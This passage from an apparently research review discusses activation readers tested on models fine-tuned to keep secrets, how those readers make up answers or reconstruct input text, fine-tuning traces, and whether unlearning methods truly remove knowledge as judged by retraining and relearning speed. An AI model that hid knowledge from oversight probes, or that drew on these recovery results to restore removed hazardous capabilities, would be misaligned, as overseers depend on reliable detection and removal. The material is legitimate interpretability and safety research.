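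Karvonen and colleagues trained each reader on the original model's hidden states and then applied it unchanged to the secret-keeping version, so each reader works like a frozen probe. Their success suggests that the fine-tuning left the original representations largely intact.

The main danger is that a reader model will make something up. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their readers to express uncertainty, and the readers often gave wrong answers when they had little information. In one test, the researchers taught target models six facts about each of 100 invented people, such as a favourite food, then gave the reader only the hidden states from a sentence containing a person's name. Readers for the open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and the reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned target models could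 answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so the readers missed most of what their targets could state.

Even a reader's correct answer may not come from the target model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked readers factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA-style reader based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%. The same underlying model also averaged 64% when given the input text instead of hidden states. With Ministral 8B, the reader scored 61% and the text-only model scored 68%.

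A reader could get such scores by reconstructing the input text from the hidden states and then answering from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues confirmed that this is feasible by training a separate model to recover the text, then giving only the recovered text to a language model. The language model matched the reader on most of the question sets.

They then created people with invented attributes, such as foods that don't exist, and taught these facts only to the target model. The readers scored zero on all six attributes. Karvonen and colleagues got better results with real-world attributes, such as pizza, which a reader can name without learning a new word.

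In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught the facts to the reader but not to the target. A faithful reader should have found nothing, yet the LatentQA-style reader answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Guessing would account for some of the correct answers, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. None of them can have come from the target, which had never learned the facts.

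*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), a follow-up, treats text reconstruction as a reason these readers are hard to evaluate. It proposes giving the readers states from several layers and tokens and training them on text that the target model produced. An overseer could also run the same question on a model known not to hold the fact, as Cywiński and colleagues did with their original models. If the reader gives the same answer for both models, it is probably not reading the secret.

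### Why narrowly trained models are easier to read

Most of these experiments fine-tune a model on one narrow subject, which can leave an unusually clear mark. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares each fine-tuned model with its original on 10,000 random texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, it averages the difference between the two models' middle-layer states:

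δ̄ = average over texts of [h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)].

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every state, plus a change that varies from text to text and averages to zero. If the varying part has a standard deviation of 1 along some axis, the average over 10,000 independent texts has a standard error of only 0.01 along that axis, so even a small c would be detectable.

δ̄ was easy to interpret. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking cakes, it pointed to tokens such as "Culinary", although the web texts weren't about food. Adding δ̄ to the model's states while it wrote produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some that played Taboo. An investigating agent given these tokens and this text was more than twice as good at identifying the fine-tuning's general purpose as agents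 that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The models probably learn a constant shift towards the subject of the fine-tuning data because every example shares that subject, so the shift lowers the loss on all of them. Removing the shift made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed this trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well.

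For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations, and internal methods were unrealistically effective on Taboo. They trained the final models on ten times as many unrelated examples as examples about the secret.

An ordinary assistant's training covers many subjects, so it is less likely to shift all the model's internal states in one direction. A secret learned gradually over several stages of training might also be spread more widely through the network. Results from narrowly trained models, including the quirky ones, may therefore overstate how easily an overseer could recover what a production model knows. Questioning methods don't depend on traces in the model's internal states, but they too have been tested only on models that learned to conceal in a single fine-tuning run.

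### What ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite

A model can also lose information without anyone intending it to. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned the encoder BERT on several language tasks and then fitted new linear probes for grammatical information. One probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. It reached 83.2% accuracy on the last layer of the original BERT, compared with about 50% for guessing. The table shows the probe's accuracy after BERT was fine-tuned on different amounts of data.

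| Fine-tuning task | Size of full dataset | After full dataset (%) | After 7,000 examples (%) | After 1,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching duplicate questions (QQP) | 364,000 | 54.1 | 77.5 | 80.2 |
| Sentence implication (MNLI) | 393,000 | 63.7 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 67,000 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 8,500 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 88.1 |

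After five passes through all the QQP data, a probe on the last layer scored barely above chance. The number of updates mattered more than the variety of the examples. When Mehrafarin and colleagues trained the model for one pass instead of five, the probe scored about 73%, and it scored about the same when they trained a model for as many steps on only 7,000 question pairs. Comparing how much two kinds of later training damage a representation is therefore misleading if one ran for much longer.

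Earlier layers lost less. The seventh layer of the full QQP model still gave 63.3%, compared with 75.9% in the original BERT, so the failure at the last layer doesn't show that the network had lost information about word order.

Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether further fine-tuning could reverse the changes. It could when the two tasks had datasets of similar size, such as SST-2 and CoLA. But when they fine-tuned a model on QQP and then on MRPC, a similar task with only 3,600 sentence pairs, the probe's accuracy stayed close to its level after QQP.

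Neither result shows whether the information had survived. Training on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, raised the probe's accuracy above its level on the original BERT. That training could have taught the model about word order again instead of uncovering what was still there. MRPC is a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, so training on it puts little pressure on the model to make swapped words easy to detect. A better test would retrain the model on material that can't itself teach the missing information.

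### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such a test. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model while preserving the rest. They define complete removal with an example about the World Health Organization, which was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. If θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the right answer, the requirement is

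I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They choose facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining data doesn't include the test answers, so if the model can give them afterwards, the information must have been in the weights.

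The experiments tested three kinds of unlearning on Llama 3 8B. The first raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text. The second trains the model on wrong answers. The third, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), scrambles the hidden states that the unwanted material produces and preserves the others. Each retraining run used 628 facts, and each test used 157.

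Their measure is the recovery rate, the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, it was at least 88% for every method. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining restored most of its accuracy on the years of events.

Recovery rates can overstate how much knowledge was recovered, because the questions had four options and guessing gives 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a model with no trace of the facts would still have a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 70.4%, which is still about 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

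Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on RMU models even though other methods can still extract the information, so it would have been wrong to conclude from a failed probe that the information was gone.

For birth years that Deeb and Roger had made up and taught to the model by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Facts from a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so tests on invented facts could overstate how well unlearning works. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information, but it stopped doing so once Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates.

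To check that the retraining test can detect facts a model hides separately for each person, researchers taught a model people's birth years by training only the first half of its layers. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, targeting some people's birth years while preserving others'. The first half didn't change during unlearning, so the facts were certainly still in the model. Accuracy on the targeted birth years fell from 98% to 35% after unlearning, and retraining raised it to 83%.

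The test could still miss facts if unlearning blocked each one in a different part of the network, because unblocking some would not unblock the others. A short retraining run may also recover nothing because it used the wrong text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that, across three unlearning methods, text with a similar sentence structure restored unwanted material more effectively than text on the same topic.

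Recovery after training on unrelated text is even stronger evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, since such text can't teach the missing facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that this kind of training almost completely restored the performance of models unlearned with RMU and another method.

### Comparison with models that never learned

Some experimenters measure how quickly a model relearns the unwanted material. A capable model may learn any new subject quickly, so they need to compare its speed with that of a control model that never had the information.

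Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a control with the same architecture on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control on both languages until the difference between their outputs was close to zero. But when they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

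A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, later learned Korean about as slowly as the control. All three models shared an architecture and had almost the same outputs, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from what remained in its weights. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

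To make unlearning more thorough, Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method and then trained a fresh network to imitate the result. The new network was much harder to retrain on the unwanted material, in some cases nearly as hard as the control.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and counted how many tokens of biology text each needed before its loss on biology matched that of a normally trained model. Weak filtering removed only biology articles, while strict filtering also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their own method, selective gradient masking, confines what the model learns from biology articles to a reserved set of weights, then sets those weights to zero.

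| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Psychologists call faster relearning of forgotten material "savings". It can be written as

savings = 1 − (tokens the unlearned model needs) / (tokens the control needs).

With weak filtering as the control, savings after RMU are 1 − 13/85, or about 85%. The masked model shows no savings. These controls were still trained on some biology, because articles on other subjects mention it, but that should speed up their relearning and make the savings look smaller.

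Savings in retraining show that a model has retained something, but they don't identify what. The English-only control had no training on Korean grammar or spelling, so the bilingual model's head start could come from a general command of Korean rather than from any particular fact. A control for facts should have the relevant skills and lack only the facts. Deeb and Roger's invented birth years make such a control possible. A model that had never learned any of these birth years, retrained on four fifths of them, scored at most 31.2% on the rest, little better than guessing.

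In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to such a control at a larger scale. They removed documents about biology that could be misused from the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter decoders, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt, so they were able to understand the facts they lacked.

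For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on unfiltered text and then suppressed the same knowledge with circuit breaking. Like RMU, circuit breaking disrupts the hidden states that unwanted material produces. Fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers.

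Even here, a rising score may reflect skill at taking tests. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the multiple-choice benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues started from, so they also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. One attack on the filtered models' hidden states was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed in this stricter format. They suspect the attack taught the models a general trick for choosing between options.

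Controls can also help locate what has survived. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studies speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, and finds that they relearn the original language faster than models new to it. To locate this advantage, the experimenters exchange groups of layers between the two kinds of model, briefly retrain the connections, and measure relearning speed again.

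Slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is absent. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with controls retrained without the unwanted class of image, giving each 20 examples and 50 training steps. Every unlearned model recovered more than the control on faces but less on handwritten digits. The digit result suggests that unlearning had made the class harder to learn. A developer who looked only for fast relearning would have passed the digit models, even though they differed from models that had never learned the class.
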